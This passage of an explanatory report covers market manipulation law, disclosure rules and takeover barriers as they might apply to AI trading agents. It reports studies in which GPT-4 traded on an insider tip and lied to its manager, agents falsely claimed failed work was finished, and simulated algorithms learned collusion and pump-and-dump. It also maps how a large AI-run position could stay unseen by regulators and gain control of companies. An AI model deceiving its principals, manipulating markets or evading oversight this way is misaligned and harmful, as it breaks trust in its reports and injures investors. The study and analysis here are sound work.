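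The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in September 2025. It treated the trades as deceptive because they sent a false signal about the price, and bankers had testified that they might not have paid if they had known why the rate moved. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*).

DRW's bids and Phillips's sales were all genuine, but DRW thought the contract was cheap and would have been pleased to have its bids accepted, while Phillips ended up with about 9 billion rand that he did not especially want. DRW's case also fell under older rules that required proof of an artificial price. Prosecutors charged Phillips under the 2010 fraud provision, which does not require that proof, so showing that the price was reasonable helps a defendant less today.

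Courts had already reached similar conclusions about shares. The Second Circuit cited a 2015 ruling against Donald Koch, an investment adviser who had bought small banks' shares near the end of the day to raise their closing prices. Under that ruling, the SEC had to prove only his intent, not that he succeeded. But the Second Circuit repeated that short selling, even in large amounts, is not manipulation by itself.

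A trader might also argue that anything an exchange's software permits is allowed. Avraham Eisenberg argued this after driving up the price of a cryptocurrency in 2022 and borrowing about $110 million against it from a trading platform. According to Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025), a platform's code can help define what users should expect, but the court did not think the code excused trades that affected prices elsewhere. The judge threw out Eisenberg's convictions in May 2025 on other grounds, including that prosecutors had brought the commodities charges in the wrong place.

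### India's case against Jane Street

The largest recent dispute over whether genuine trades were manipulative involves Jane Street. In July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused it of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares.

SEBI's main example was 17 January 2024, a day when options on the index expired. It alleged that Jane Street spent about ₹43.7 billion ($525 million) that morning on bank shares and futures, which pushed the index up. Meanwhile, the firm used options to build a bet, more than seven times as large, that the index would fall. It then sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. By SEBI's count, the firm lost about ₹620 million on the shares and futures and made about ₹7.35 billion on the options.

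On other days, SEBI said, the firm traded heavily towards the close to move the index in favour of its options. SEBI called this "Extended Marking the Close", according to Mint's *Inside Jane Street's SAT Challenge Against SEBI*. SEBI barred the firm from the market and ordered it to put ₹4,843 crore, or about $567 million, in escrow. Jane Street promptly paid the sum, about five days of its 2025 revenue, and SEBI let it resume trading.

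Jane Street says it did nothing wrong and was doing ordinary arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the equivalent where it is expensive. If options implied a higher value for the index than the shares did, it made sense to buy the shares and bet against the index with options. This is a reasonable defence, because such arbitrage keeps prices in line. But an arbitrageur normally keeps the two sides about equal. If SEBI's figures are right, most of the options bet had no matching shares, and Jane Street would have to show that it had an honest reason to expect the index to fall.

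The firm also told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the investigation was "biased" and "pre-determined", according to Tiwari's *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'*. It said an earlier review by the National Stock Exchange had given it a "clean chit", but Outlook Business' *Sebi vs Jane Street* says that review covered only a few shares during the first hour of trading. SEBI refused to hand over some documents because, sources said, they could reveal confidential leads or methods. The tribunal then told SEBI to explain the refusal and pause its own hearings, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jane Street vs SEBI*.

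Business Today's *Jane Street vs Sebi* (2026) reported that the appeal was still undecided in late February 2026, when the tribunal adjourned a hearing. The allegations remain unproven, but the case shows that a regulator can act long before a court rules. SEBI's investigation began by chance in April 2024, prompted by press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused former employees of taking a secret Indian strategy to a rival.

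### When a model chose the trades

Phillips wrote down what he was trying to do, but a model that has learned from experience which orders make money may leave no such record. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's 2026 Jackson Hole conference, argues that people may be unable, even in principle, to interpret an AI agent's decision rule in human concepts. If that is right, asking a jury what the agent was trying to do may not produce a useful answer.

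The problem is smaller for agents built on language models, because they often write out their reasoning before they act. This written reasoning could be as damaging as Phillips's messages, although it does not always reflect why the model acted.

Investigators could also test a model in a way they can't test a human trader. The jury in Phillips's case had to guess whether he would have sold the same dollars without the option. If the trader were a model and the principal had kept a copy of it and its data, an investigator could remove the option from the data, run the model again and see whether it still sold. One run would prove little if the model's choices were partly random, but a thousand might settle the question.

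Spoofing law provides another partial answer. Spoofing means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone accepts it, to make supply or demand look larger than it is. This also requires intent, but the pattern of orders can help prove it. In 2015, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia, whose program placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. The appeals court said his trading was "highly unusual" compared with that of legitimate traders, which supported the finding of intent. Prosecutors also had testimony from the programmer who had followed Coscia's instructions. If a model taught itself to spoof, prosecutors would have only the pattern of orders as evidence of intent.

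Duties to supervise avoid the question of intent almost entirely, because a regulator can punish a firm for neglecting them even if nobody meant any harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists American and European rules that require limits on orders before they reach the market, a switch to stop the software, checks for manipulative patterns and thorough records. But many of these duties apply to brokers and regulated trading firms, so a private owner who lets an agent trade through an ordinary brokerage account has fewer of them.

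The principal might also be liable for the agent's trades. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, what an employee or other agent does at work counts as the employer's act, but Congress wrote that rule for people. A court could instead treat an AI agent as a tool and its orders as the principal's orders. That would establish who placed the orders, but not what anyone intended. A criminal conviction for commodities fraud requires a wilful violation, so a principal who had no idea what the agent was doing would probably not be convicted.

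The CFTC's fraud rule fills part of this gap because it covers people who act "intentionally or recklessly", though lawyers dispute whether recklessness should be enough when the trades are genuine. A principal who ignored a warning would be in a weak legal position. SEBI similarly complained that Jane Street had disregarded warnings in February 2025.

Manipulation law fits worst when an AI system has aims of its own and the account holder is innocent. Only the AI system would have a guilty purpose, and the law does not recognise it as a party. The holder might sincerely believe that the trades were sound investments. An American regulator might struggle to punish anyone, but it could still ask a court to freeze the account, and the broker could close it.

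### What trading algorithms learn in simulations

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that an AI model might "learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and try to make such events more likely. The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025) reports that the committee also feared models could help manipulate markets without their managers' knowledge. The committee did not claim to have seen this happen, but researchers have since produced several versions of it in simulated markets.

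#### Collusion without an agreement

Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated trading algorithms that had private information and learned by trial and error. The algorithms could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, and all earned more.

The earlier Kyle example shows why this pays. A share costs $100 and is worth $102, and each share ordered raises the price by a hundredth of a cent. Two competing traders who know the true value would each order about 6,667 shares and make $4,444. If each ordered only 5,000, the price would rise less and each would make $5,000.

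Either trader could cheat, however, by ordering 7,500 shares while the other stuck to 5,000. The cheat would make $5,625, a gain of $625. But the price would rise further than usual, and the other trader could respond by competing fully for the next two rounds. The cheat would then make about $1,111 less over those rounds, which is more than it gained. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, calls this a "price-trigger" strategy. It works only if prices are not too efficient, the traders' information advantage is not too extreme and there are not too many informed traders.

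The algorithms can also collude through "artificial stupidity". An algorithm that loses money on large orders by chance may stop placing them and never learn that they are usually profitable. If all the algorithms learn in the same flawed way, they all avoid large orders. This can happen even when prices are efficient.

American competition law mainly punishes agreements, and these algorithms collude without one. Placing a smaller order than one could is not ordinarily manipulation either. Learned collusion may therefore be one of the few ways to exploit market power that is still legal, and it weakens the sceptics' argument that competition between AIs would erode the profits. With ten informed traders in the same example, full competition would cut their combined profit from $10,000 to about $3,300, so jointly limiting their orders would triple it. However, the price-trigger strategy might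 fail with that many traders. They would also have to share the gains, so collusion could make a group of firms richer without giving any of them a lead over the others.

#### Learning to pump and dump

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, placed a learning algorithm in a simulated market where trades moved the price permanently, but a large trade moved it barely more than a small one. For example, 20 purchases of one share each might raise the price by 20 cents, while a single sale of 20 shares would lower it by only about 1.3 cents. If other trading costs are low enough, a trader can make money by buying gradually and selling all at once, without knowing anything about the company.

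The algorithm started and finished each run with no shares, so it could profit only from its own effect on the price. It had no advance information about the weakness, but it found profitable strategies at medium levels of volatility. At those levels it also beat a conventional method that used the right formula but had to estimate the formula's parameters from the same amount of data. The conventional method did better in calm markets, and neither worked in very volatile ones.

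This is good evidence that a profit-seeking algorithm can discover manipulation by itself. It is weaker evidence of how much money the algorithm could make, because the researchers built in the weakness and made it large. If the square-root law holds regardless of how an order is split, 20 small purchases would raise the price by about as much as one large sale would lower it, and this trick would fail.

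#### Planning ahead

*How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes newer work by Dou and Goldstein in which AI traders also plan ahead. The simulated market includes trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The AI traders learn to buy together until the trend-followers join in, then sell to them at the inflated price. They can do the same in reverse by driving a price too low.

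This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion because once a bubble is large, each AI trader is tempted to sell before the others. And if no bubble forms, the others have little chance to punish a trader who failed to cooperate. Dou (2026) reports in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that the AI traders still sustained it when there was enough trend-following, again "without communication or shared intent".

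People who bought shares to lure in trend-followers would break section 9. The AI traders' orders would look much the same, but a prosecutor would have to show that somebody had that purpose. This strategy fits the trading route better than learned collusion does, because it takes money from a large group of ordinary investors. It has so far worked only in simulations, where the trend-followers keep following trends however often they lose.

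Learning agents can also destabilise a market without manipulating it. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) models agents that can join a herd of trend-followers or bet against it. Betting against the herd loses money on average, so the agents either join it or stay out. In one example, a run of falling prices lasts an average of 6.3 periods when the herd dominates and 1.2 when traders who bet against trends dominate, although the two markets are equally volatile. Manipulation law would not prevent this, because following a trend is legal.

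### A language model with an inside tip

An AI agent can also break the law through insider trading, which usually means trading on important information that is not public, in breach of a duty to keep it confidential or not to profit from it.

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this with GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. They told it to manage a portfolio for a struggling fictional firm that needed better results. Its manager had made clear that the firm did not approve of insider trading, but when GPT-4 received a tip about a secret merger, it usually bought the shares anyway. It then usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade, and often repeated the lie when asked directly.

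*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that this does not show that the model formed its own intention to deceive. GPT-4 was playing a part in a story that pointed strongly towards the trade, and once it had bought the shares, hiding the reason was a natural way to continue. The model also traded on the tip much less often when its instructions strongly discouraged it. These are fair criticisms of the test as evidence about the model's motives, but the trade in the principal's account would have been illegal whether the model was scheming or acting out a story.

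GPT-4 is now old, but researchers still use the scenario. *When Agents Collude* (2026) repeats it under five kinds of pressure. In one of them, the agent learns that regulators are watching closely and will probably catch it. Another version splits the job among three agents to test whether they cooperate to make the trade and cover it up.

AI agents also give false reports outside this scenario. *AgentDecept* (2026) put nine models under pressure in 477 tasks unrelated to trading and compared what each agent reported with what it had done. Rates of deception varied widely between models. Some agents said they had finished work that had failed, and others left out problems they knew about. A principal who wants an AI agent to stay within the law should therefore check the agent's orders against the information the agent had when it placed them, rather than rely on its explanation.

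## Who would notice a large hidden position

US regulators can usually see a large trade in listed shares by the next morning, but the public may not learn who is buying until the buyer owns more than 5% of a company. Swaps, which let a trader profit from shares it does not own, can stay out of public view for longer. Sceptics who doubt that an AI could gain decisive power by trading expect rivals and governments to react in time, which requires them to know about the position.

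### One position, from the first order to 10% of a company

Suppose a newly formed American company gives an AI agent money to invest. Each trading day from the start of January, the agent buys $20 million of shares in a business worth $40 billion. If the share price stays the same, the company will own 5% of the business in late May and 10% in October.

Before the agent can trade, a broker must identify the customer. If the customer is a person, the broker collects a name, address, date of birth and identity number. For a company, the broker generally also needs the names of anyone who owns 25% or more and one person who runs it. These checks identify the people behind an account but not the software that makes its decisions. Since an AI cannot hold legal title to shares, the broker's file would look the same whether the agent was obedient or had aims of its own.

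The agent's orders then go into the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that the SEC required after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Brokers must report every order, change, cancellation and trade in listed shares and options by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. Each customer still has a single code across all brokers, but an investigator who spots a suspicious pattern may have to ask a broker who the customer is.

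On its first day, the company also becomes a "large trader", which SEC rules define as anyone who trades at least $20 million or 2 million shares in a day, or ten times either amount in a month. It has to register, normally within ten days, and give its brokers an identification number to attach to its trades. The SEC keeps the registration confidential.

The public finds out much later. Investment managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares must publish their holdings on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. But a manager that passes $100 million for the first time doesn't have to file until February of the following year. The company in the example would pass that level within a week and could wait more than 12 months to report its holdings.

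The 5% rule would expose a large hidden position first. Anyone who gains the power to vote or sell more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must file Schedule 13D within five business days. A passive investor, who does not want to influence control of the company, can file the shorter Schedule 13G instead. Banks, registered advisers and similar institutions that are also passive usually have until 45 days after the quarter ends to file it. The form and deadline therefore depend largely on the investor's purpose, which also matters in manipulation law.

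| Point in the example | Who learns of it | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the account | the broker | around the time the account opens | no |
| Each order | the SEC and the exchanges' regulators | 8 a.m. on the next trading day | no |
| $20 million in a day | the SEC, through large-trader registration | normally ten days | no |
| $100 million at the end of a month | everyone, through Form 13F | the following February, then quarterly | yes |
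| More than 5% of the votes | everyone, through Schedule 13D or 13G | five business days for most buyers | yes |
| More than 10% of the shares | everyone, through insider reports | ten days, then two business days for each trade | yes |

The agent could buy another $100 million of shares, only a quarter of a percent of the business, between passing 5% and filing. A faster buyer could gain more from the delay. The SEC sued Elon Musk in January 2025, alleging that he disclosed his Twitter stake 11 days late in 2022 and so underpaid by at least $150 million for shares he bought in the meantime. Penalties for late reports are usually much smaller than that. In September 2024, the SEC fined 23 people and companies a total of about $3.8 million for late reports of holdings and trades.

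A very rich trader could also buy shares in every US listed company while staying below 5% of each. Five percent of all US listed shares is worth about $3.4 trillion. The quarterly reports would still reveal holdings that large, and small stakes give little control over any one company. Merger law may also require the buyer to notify the antitrust authorities privately before a large purchase.

### Futures and European rules

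The CFTC learns about large futures positions even faster, because brokers report every day on any customer whose position reaches a set size. That threshold is 200 contracts (20,000 ounces) for gold and 350 contracts (350,000 barrels) for the main American crude oil contract. The public sees only weekly totals for broad groups of traders.

A clearing house also monitors its member firms' positions, but only in the trades it clears. It does not automatically see the metal a trader keeps in a private vault or the trader's swaps with a bank, and neither did the Hunt brothers' brokers in 1980.

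European investors have to disclose stakes under rules that count many of the swaps that American rules leave out.

| | First public threshold for shares | Time to report | Do cash-settled swaps count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | more than 5% | five business days for most buyers | generally not |
| United Kingdom | 3%, then every further 1% | two trading days for British companies | yes |
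| European Union | 5%, though countries can set a lower level | up to four trading days | yes |

Germany's disclosure threshold for shareholdings is 3%. Porsche's options on Volkswagen stayed hidden in 2008 because German rules did not count contracts that paid out in cash. EU law now requires such contracts to be counted.

The EU also requires investment firms to report their trades to regulators by the end of the next working day. If an algorithm inside the firm made the investment decision, the report must identify the algorithm. Of these rules, this one comes closest to recording what an AI did. But it covers only regulated firms, so if a private customer traded through an AI agent, the report would name the customer, not the agent.

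### Archegos: a huge position that few people could see

Bill Hwang's trading through his investment firm, Archegos, is the best-known case of a trader building an enormous position in listed companies without public disclosure. Hwang's previous hedge fund pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012 and settled insider trading allegations. He then returned outside investors' money and kept trading as a family office, a firm that invests one family's wealth. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by lawyers and directors who investigated the bank's losses, put Archegos's starting capital at about $500 million.

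#### How the swaps worked

Archegos mainly used total return swaps. In these contracts, a bank pays its client the gains on shares the client does not own, and the client pays the bank for any losses, plus a fee. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself. Suppose a client signs a swap on $100 million of shares and puts down $7.5 million. If the shares rise by 10%, the bank pays the client $10 million, but if they fall by 10%, the client owes the bank $10 million, which is more than the deposit.

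The bank legally owns those shares, so any public filing about them names the bank. The client has no vote and generally has no duty to disclose under the American 5% rule.

Credit Suisse required Archegos to deposit about 20% of the value of each swap until 2019, when it lowered this to 7.5% after Archegos told it that a rival asked for less. The deposit also stayed the same in dollars when the shares rose. In the example, if the shares doubled, the $7.5 million would cover only 3.75% of the position. The bank would also owe the client a $100 million gain, enough for the deposits on another $1.3 billion of swaps.

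A trader can grow very quickly without new investors. Prosecutors said that Archegos's own money rose from about $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion in a year, and its total positions from $10 billion to more than $160 billion. Its buying helped raise the prices of the shares it had bet on, which gave it more money to bet with.

#### The collapse

By 8 March 2021, Archegos had $20 billion of positions in Credit Suisse's swap business, where the next-largest client had $5 billion. One of Archegos's positions was worth $3.3 billion and covered more than 8% of the underlying company's available shares.

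Two weeks later, its largest holding, the media company ViacomCBS, began to fall. Tencent Music, another holding, lost 20% on 24 March. Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion the next morning, but Archegos had used up its cash on other banks' margin calls. That evening, Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9–10 billion of its own money left. It asked them to wait while it sold gradually. They refused, and on 26 March Credit Suisse declared it in default and began selling.

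The banks together lost about $10 billion, just over half of it at Credit Suisse, according to Hetzner (2021). Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025) reports that other investors sued Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs for insider trading and lost. The appeals court reasoned partly that banks dealing with Archegos at arm's length owed it no special duty of loyalty. Lenders are therefore among the first to learn that a large trader is in trouble, and may be able to use that knowledge to protect themselves.

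#### What each bank could not see

Credit Suisse held about a sixth of Archegos's final $120 billion in positions. It could not see Archegos's swaps with other banks, and the investigators thought Archegos had probably deceived it about their size. If several banks hold the same shares for the same client, each may think it can sell its own within days, but they cannot all do so at once.

Even so, Credit Suisse knew enough to worry. In August 2020, one measure of its possible loss was more than 25 times its limit. In December, Archegos told the bank that its five largest bets on rising prices were worth 175% of Archegos's capital. An analyst warned in early 2021 that other banks probably held the same positions and that a round of margin calls could force a sale. Yet between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse paid $2.4 billion of spare margin back to Archegos, partly because it did not want to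 lose the client.

The lenders to Sumitomo's copper traders had behaved similarly. A bank can often see more of a client's position than a regulator can, but it earns fees for as long as the client keeps trading. The banks serving an AI trader with a record of large profits might be just as reluctant to ask questions.

#### The convictions

A jury convicted Hwang in July 2024 of racketeering, fraud and market manipulation, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. His victims included at least nine investment banks, according to the Justice Department's *Founder And Head Of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced*. His finance chief, Patrick Halligan, was also found guilty of racketeering and fraud. Edward Imperatore, a lawyer quoted by Morrison Foerster (2024), called the definition of manipulation "a murky area of the law" but doubted that appeals would succeed. Hwang was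 free on bail in March 2026 while he appealed.

The prosecution depended on lies to the banks and on trades meant to move prices. Keeping the swaps secret was not itself a crime. A trader that told its banks the truth could lawfully have hidden the same kind of position from the public, although honest answers would probably have led the banks to demand larger deposits. To gain control of the companies, the trader would eventually have had to replace the swaps with shares, which count towards the 5% disclosure threshold.

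### What regulators changed after Archegos

Since November 2021, parties to swaps on American shares have had to report the swaps to data repositories that the SEC can search. In principle, the SEC could now add up one client's swaps at nine banks, which none of the banks can do alone.

The SEC also proposed to make the largest positions public. Its proposed Rule 10B-1 of December 2021 would have required a trader to report its swaps and related holdings in one company's shares by the next business day after they reached $300 million or 5% of the shares, whichever was smaller. Archegos's $3.3 billion position at Credit Suisse was 11 times the dollar threshold. Under the rule, every bank and the company whose shares were involved would have learned about it.

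Opponents of the proposal argued that rivals would copy or trade against anyone who had to reveal a position so quickly. That would hurt traders, especially those who have spent years on research, and a forced seller could lose heavily if everyone knew what it had to sell. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025. The agency has also postponed until 2028 a rule that would require managers to report large short positions every month.

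The withdrawal left regulators with their private data, but competitors, journalists and the companies themselves lost a chance to notice a trader early. Outsiders had helped expose Sumitomo's copper trader and prompt SEBI's investigation of Jane Street.

The newer system was tested in July 2026, when Situational Awareness, the hedge fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, was forced to sell shares. The following month, Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) reported that the SEC had demanded information from major banks about the fund's trading. Dina's *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (2026), citing the New York Times, identifies the four banks as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America.

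The subpoenas arrived about a month after the crisis, when the fund had already sold. They do not mean that anyone broke the law, and the fund said it would cooperate. They also do not prove that the SEC lacked data, because investigators also want messages and loan terms that no database contains.

The public was further behind. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reported in mid-November that the fund had built a large new portfolio of AI-related shares and options before prices fell in October. That delay is about what the 45-day rule for quarterly reports would produce.

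### Who is behind a company, and who is acting together

Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most small US companies to tell the Treasury about their beneficial owners, the people who really control or profit from them. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which removed more than 99% of the about 32 million companies it had expected to report. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report, and they do not have to name American owners.

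The exemption mainly slows investigators trying to connect companies, because they must ask one bank or broker at a time instead of searching a single list for every company that one person controls. Brokers must still identify their customers, and the register would not have been public.

Britain, by contrast, publishes the names of people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and in November 2025 it began phasing in compulsory identity checks for them. EU countries keep similar registers, but the EU's top court ruled in 2022 that these could not be open to everyone. Journalists and others now generally have to show a legitimate interest to see them.

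A large position is also harder to notice when no single person controls the accounts. American ownership rules treat several shareholders as one only if they act together to buy, hold, vote or sell. Three investors with 3% each have to report a combined 9% if they agree to act together, but none of them has to report anything if they reach the same conclusion independently. The SEC said in 2023 that an agreement can be informal, but that investors who merely do the same thing at the same time do not form a group.

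This rule, like position limits, is hard to apply to copies of one AI model. If the company that runs two customers' agents has the power to decide how both customers vote or when they sell, the law can treat that company as the beneficial owner of both stakes. If each customer keeps that power and only follows the agent's advice, the law probably can't. An AI with its own aims could in theory influence many people who had never heard of one another, and each could truthfully deny having agreed to act together.

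Regulators might notice a position spread across thousands of accounts, because the audit trail would show the accounts making similar trades. But similar trades are common. Millions of people buy the same index funds every month, and popular trading apps encourage customers to buy the same shares. Investigators could use the pattern to decide where to look, but they couldn't tell from it whether the trades had a common purpose.

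### Can regulators use what they collect?

Both American market regulators have lost staff. The SEC had about 4,200 employees in May 2025, down from 5,000 a year earlier, and the CFTC lost about a fifth of its staff over fiscal 2025. Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* reports that five commissioners left the CFTC during 2025. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, began 2026 as the only member of a commission that normally has five.

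The regulators are also bringing fewer cases. In fiscal 2025, which ended in September, the SEC brought 456 enforcement actions, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). That was the lowest number in at least 20 years, as Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen noted. The SEC also closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case, a figure it had never published before.

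The decline then steepened. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) counted 92 actions between October 2025 and March 2026, against 312 in the same months a year earlier. It suggested that new leadership, low staffing and the longest government shutdown in US history all contributed. FIA (2026), a futures industry trade association, counted 58 CFTC actions in fiscal 2024 and described a significant drop under the new administration.

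These counts are a poor measure of whether regulators would miss a dangerous trader. Many past cases were about late paperwork or poor record-keeping, and an agency can drop those and still pursue manipulation. The CFTC's new enforcement director said in March 2026 that the agency would do roughly that. *New CFTC Enforcement Director Speaks on Priorities* (Yatter, Young and Federico, 2026) lists market manipulation and insider trading among the agency's five main concerns. A trader with hundreds of billions of dollars would also attract more attention than an ordinary suspect. The staff cuts are more worrying. No regulator has a single record of everything a trader owns worldwide, so staff have to connect a swap at one bank with a futures position and a set of companies in another country.

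Regulators hope that AI can do some of this work. Selig said in October 2026 that the CFTC was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Chris Davis, 4 December 2026) reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications. Financial regulators have trouble hiring and are building AI agents to cope, as banks have done (PYMNTS, *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, 2026).

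Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a limited role for such agents. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said they could help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence while human specialists still made the difficult judgments, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). In Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026), supervisors said it was challenging to move quickly while keeping their data and governance in order.

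AI should help regulators most where they already have the data but too few people to read it. The Consolidated Audit Trail takes in billions of records a day, and a model could search them for linked accounts far faster than analysts could. The model could not find a position that nobody has to report, and its ability to link accounts would depend on the accuracy of the identities in the files. A trading AI might also be more capable than the regulator's, since trading firms can pay more for models and staff. But unlike any trader, the regulator can see everyone's orders and compel a bank or broker to answer questions.

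## Whether shares can be turned into control of companies and assets

An investor with $100 billion could lawfully buy control of many large companies, but would usually need the consent of their directors, their other shareholders or a regulator. A chip maker, a power utility, a bank and a lot of farmland would each be hard to acquire for different reasons, and money helps much more with some of these obstacles than with others.

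### The price of control

Buyers of whole listed companies commonly pay about 30% more than the market price, because shareholders who were content to keep their shares need a reason to sell. At that premium, a company with a market value of $77 billion costs $100 billion. If the company is worth no more under its new owner, the buyer loses $23 billion.

Buying a majority stake costs less than buying the whole company. At the same premium, $100 billion would buy 51% of a company worth about $150 billion. But a majority owner has to treat the remaining shareholders fairly, and they can sue if the owner puts its own interests ahead of theirs, for example by moving the company's cash into its other businesses.

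An investor with $100 billion could buy control of any American bank except the largest, and of most listed power companies. The same sum would buy only a small stake in a leading chip company. Nvidia was worth $5 trillion in October 2025, so $100 billion would have bought 2% of it. The investor could instead build chip factories, which would not require the agreement of existing shareholders. The first three that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC planned in Arizona had a combined budget of $65 billion. However, a new owner would also need engineers who know how to run such a factory, most of whom work for TSMC and its few competitors.

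A buyer can take over a company quickly when the company's directors approve. In July 2016, the Japanese investment company SoftBank offered about $32 billion for Arm, a British company whose chip designs are in most mobile phones. It paid 43% above the market price, and the deal closed in seven weeks.

### What directors and founders can do

If the directors of an American company object to a buyer, the company can adopt a poison pill. This gives every other shareholder the right to buy new shares at a discount once the buyer's stake passes a set level, often between 10% and 20%.

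Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $100 each, and a buyer acquires 15 million. The pill lets the owners of the other 85 million shares buy one new share for $50 for each share they own. If they all do, there are 185 million shares, and the buyer's stake falls from 15% to about 8%. The company has gained $4.25 billion in cash, but each share is worth only about $77, and the buyer has lost about $345 million to the other shareholders. A richer buyer could afford the loss but would face the same dilution again if the directors adopted another pill. In practice, buyers almost always stop below the limit that triggers the pill.

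A buyer can still ask the other shareholders to elect directors who will remove the pill. Some companies slow this down with a staggered board, on which only a third of the directors come up for election each year, so winning a majority of the seats takes two annual meetings.

Air Products, an industrial gas company, tried this against its rival Airgas. In 2010, Airgas shareholders elected all three Air Products nominees, but the new directors agreed with the rest of the board that the offer was too low. In 2011, a Delaware court let Airgas keep its poison pill, and Air Products gave up its bid of $70 a share. Another company later agreed to pay $143 a share for Airgas. An AI might choose its nominees more carefully than Air Products did, but directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, and a nominee who simply obeyed the investor could be sued.

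Founders' shares are a firmer obstacle. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 13% of the shares but about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He could still outvote a trader who bought every other Meta share. A trader can gain control of such a company only by persuading the founder to sell.

British rules give shareholders more say over takeovers and directors less. Directors generally cannot block a bid without shareholders' approval, so poison pills are rare. But anyone who reaches 30% of a company's votes, alone or with allies, must offer to buy all the other shares for cash, at no less than the highest price they paid in the previous 12 months. A buyer therefore cannot take working control of a British company with a 35% stake without offering to buy out the other shareholders. Most of Europe has a similar rule, but the United States has no federal equivalent.

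These defences more often delay a takeover and raise its cost than prevent it. Twitter adopted a poison pill in April 2022 to stop Elon Musk from acquiring more than 15% of its shares, and ten days later its directors agreed to sell him the company for $44 billion. Delaware law also pushes directors towards accepting a high offer, because once a company has decided to sell control for cash, they must seek the best price reasonably available. A patient trader with plenty of money would get control of many of the companies it wanted.

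### What antitrust law restricts

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US law, bans buying shares or assets if the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. It covers partial stakes as well as full mergers. It exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the owner doesn't use them to reduce competition.

The authorities usually learn of large purchases in advance. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a buyer whose holding in a company would exceed $133.9 million, the basic threshold for 2026, may have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and wait, usually 30 days, before buying. If it is buying the shares on the stock market, it must also notify the company. An AI agent buying $20 million of shares a day could therefore have to reveal itself to the company within seven trading days, months before it reached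 the 5% stake that requires public disclosure.

Investors are exempt from this if they hold no more than 10% of the votes and buy solely for investment, meaning they do not intend to take part in basic business decisions. In 2016, the hedge fund ValueAct paid $11 million to settle a claim that it had used this exemption while planning to influence the oil service companies Halliburton and Baker Hughes. A trader that wants control cannot lawfully use the exemption, even for its first few percent.

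The notification form has changed twice in two years, though the duty to notify remained in force throughout. A longer form, which required companies to explain their deals in more detail and hand over more documents, took effect in February 2025, but a Texas court struck it down on 12 February 2026. An appeals court let that ruling take effect on 19 March, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay*, although the FTC said it would still accept the longer form from anyone who preferred it. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, noted that the FTC had appealed.

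SoftBank's purchase of the chip designer Arm caused little antitrust trouble because SoftBank had no rival chip business. When the chip company Nvidia tried to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion, the FTC sued because Nvidia's competitors depended on Arm's designs. Nvidia dropped the deal in 2022.

Whether the buyer already owns a competitor also matters for larger purchases. Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery joined two major film studios, and several states sued to stop it. They settled in September 2026 in return for concessions (Law360, *States Settle Challenge Of Paramount's Warner Bros. Deal*). Law360 valued the deal at $110 billion and the Associated Press' *States settle lawsuit over Paramount-Warner merger* (2026) at $81 billion, a gap that probably reflects Warner's debts. The states would have had much less to object to if the buyer had owned no studio.

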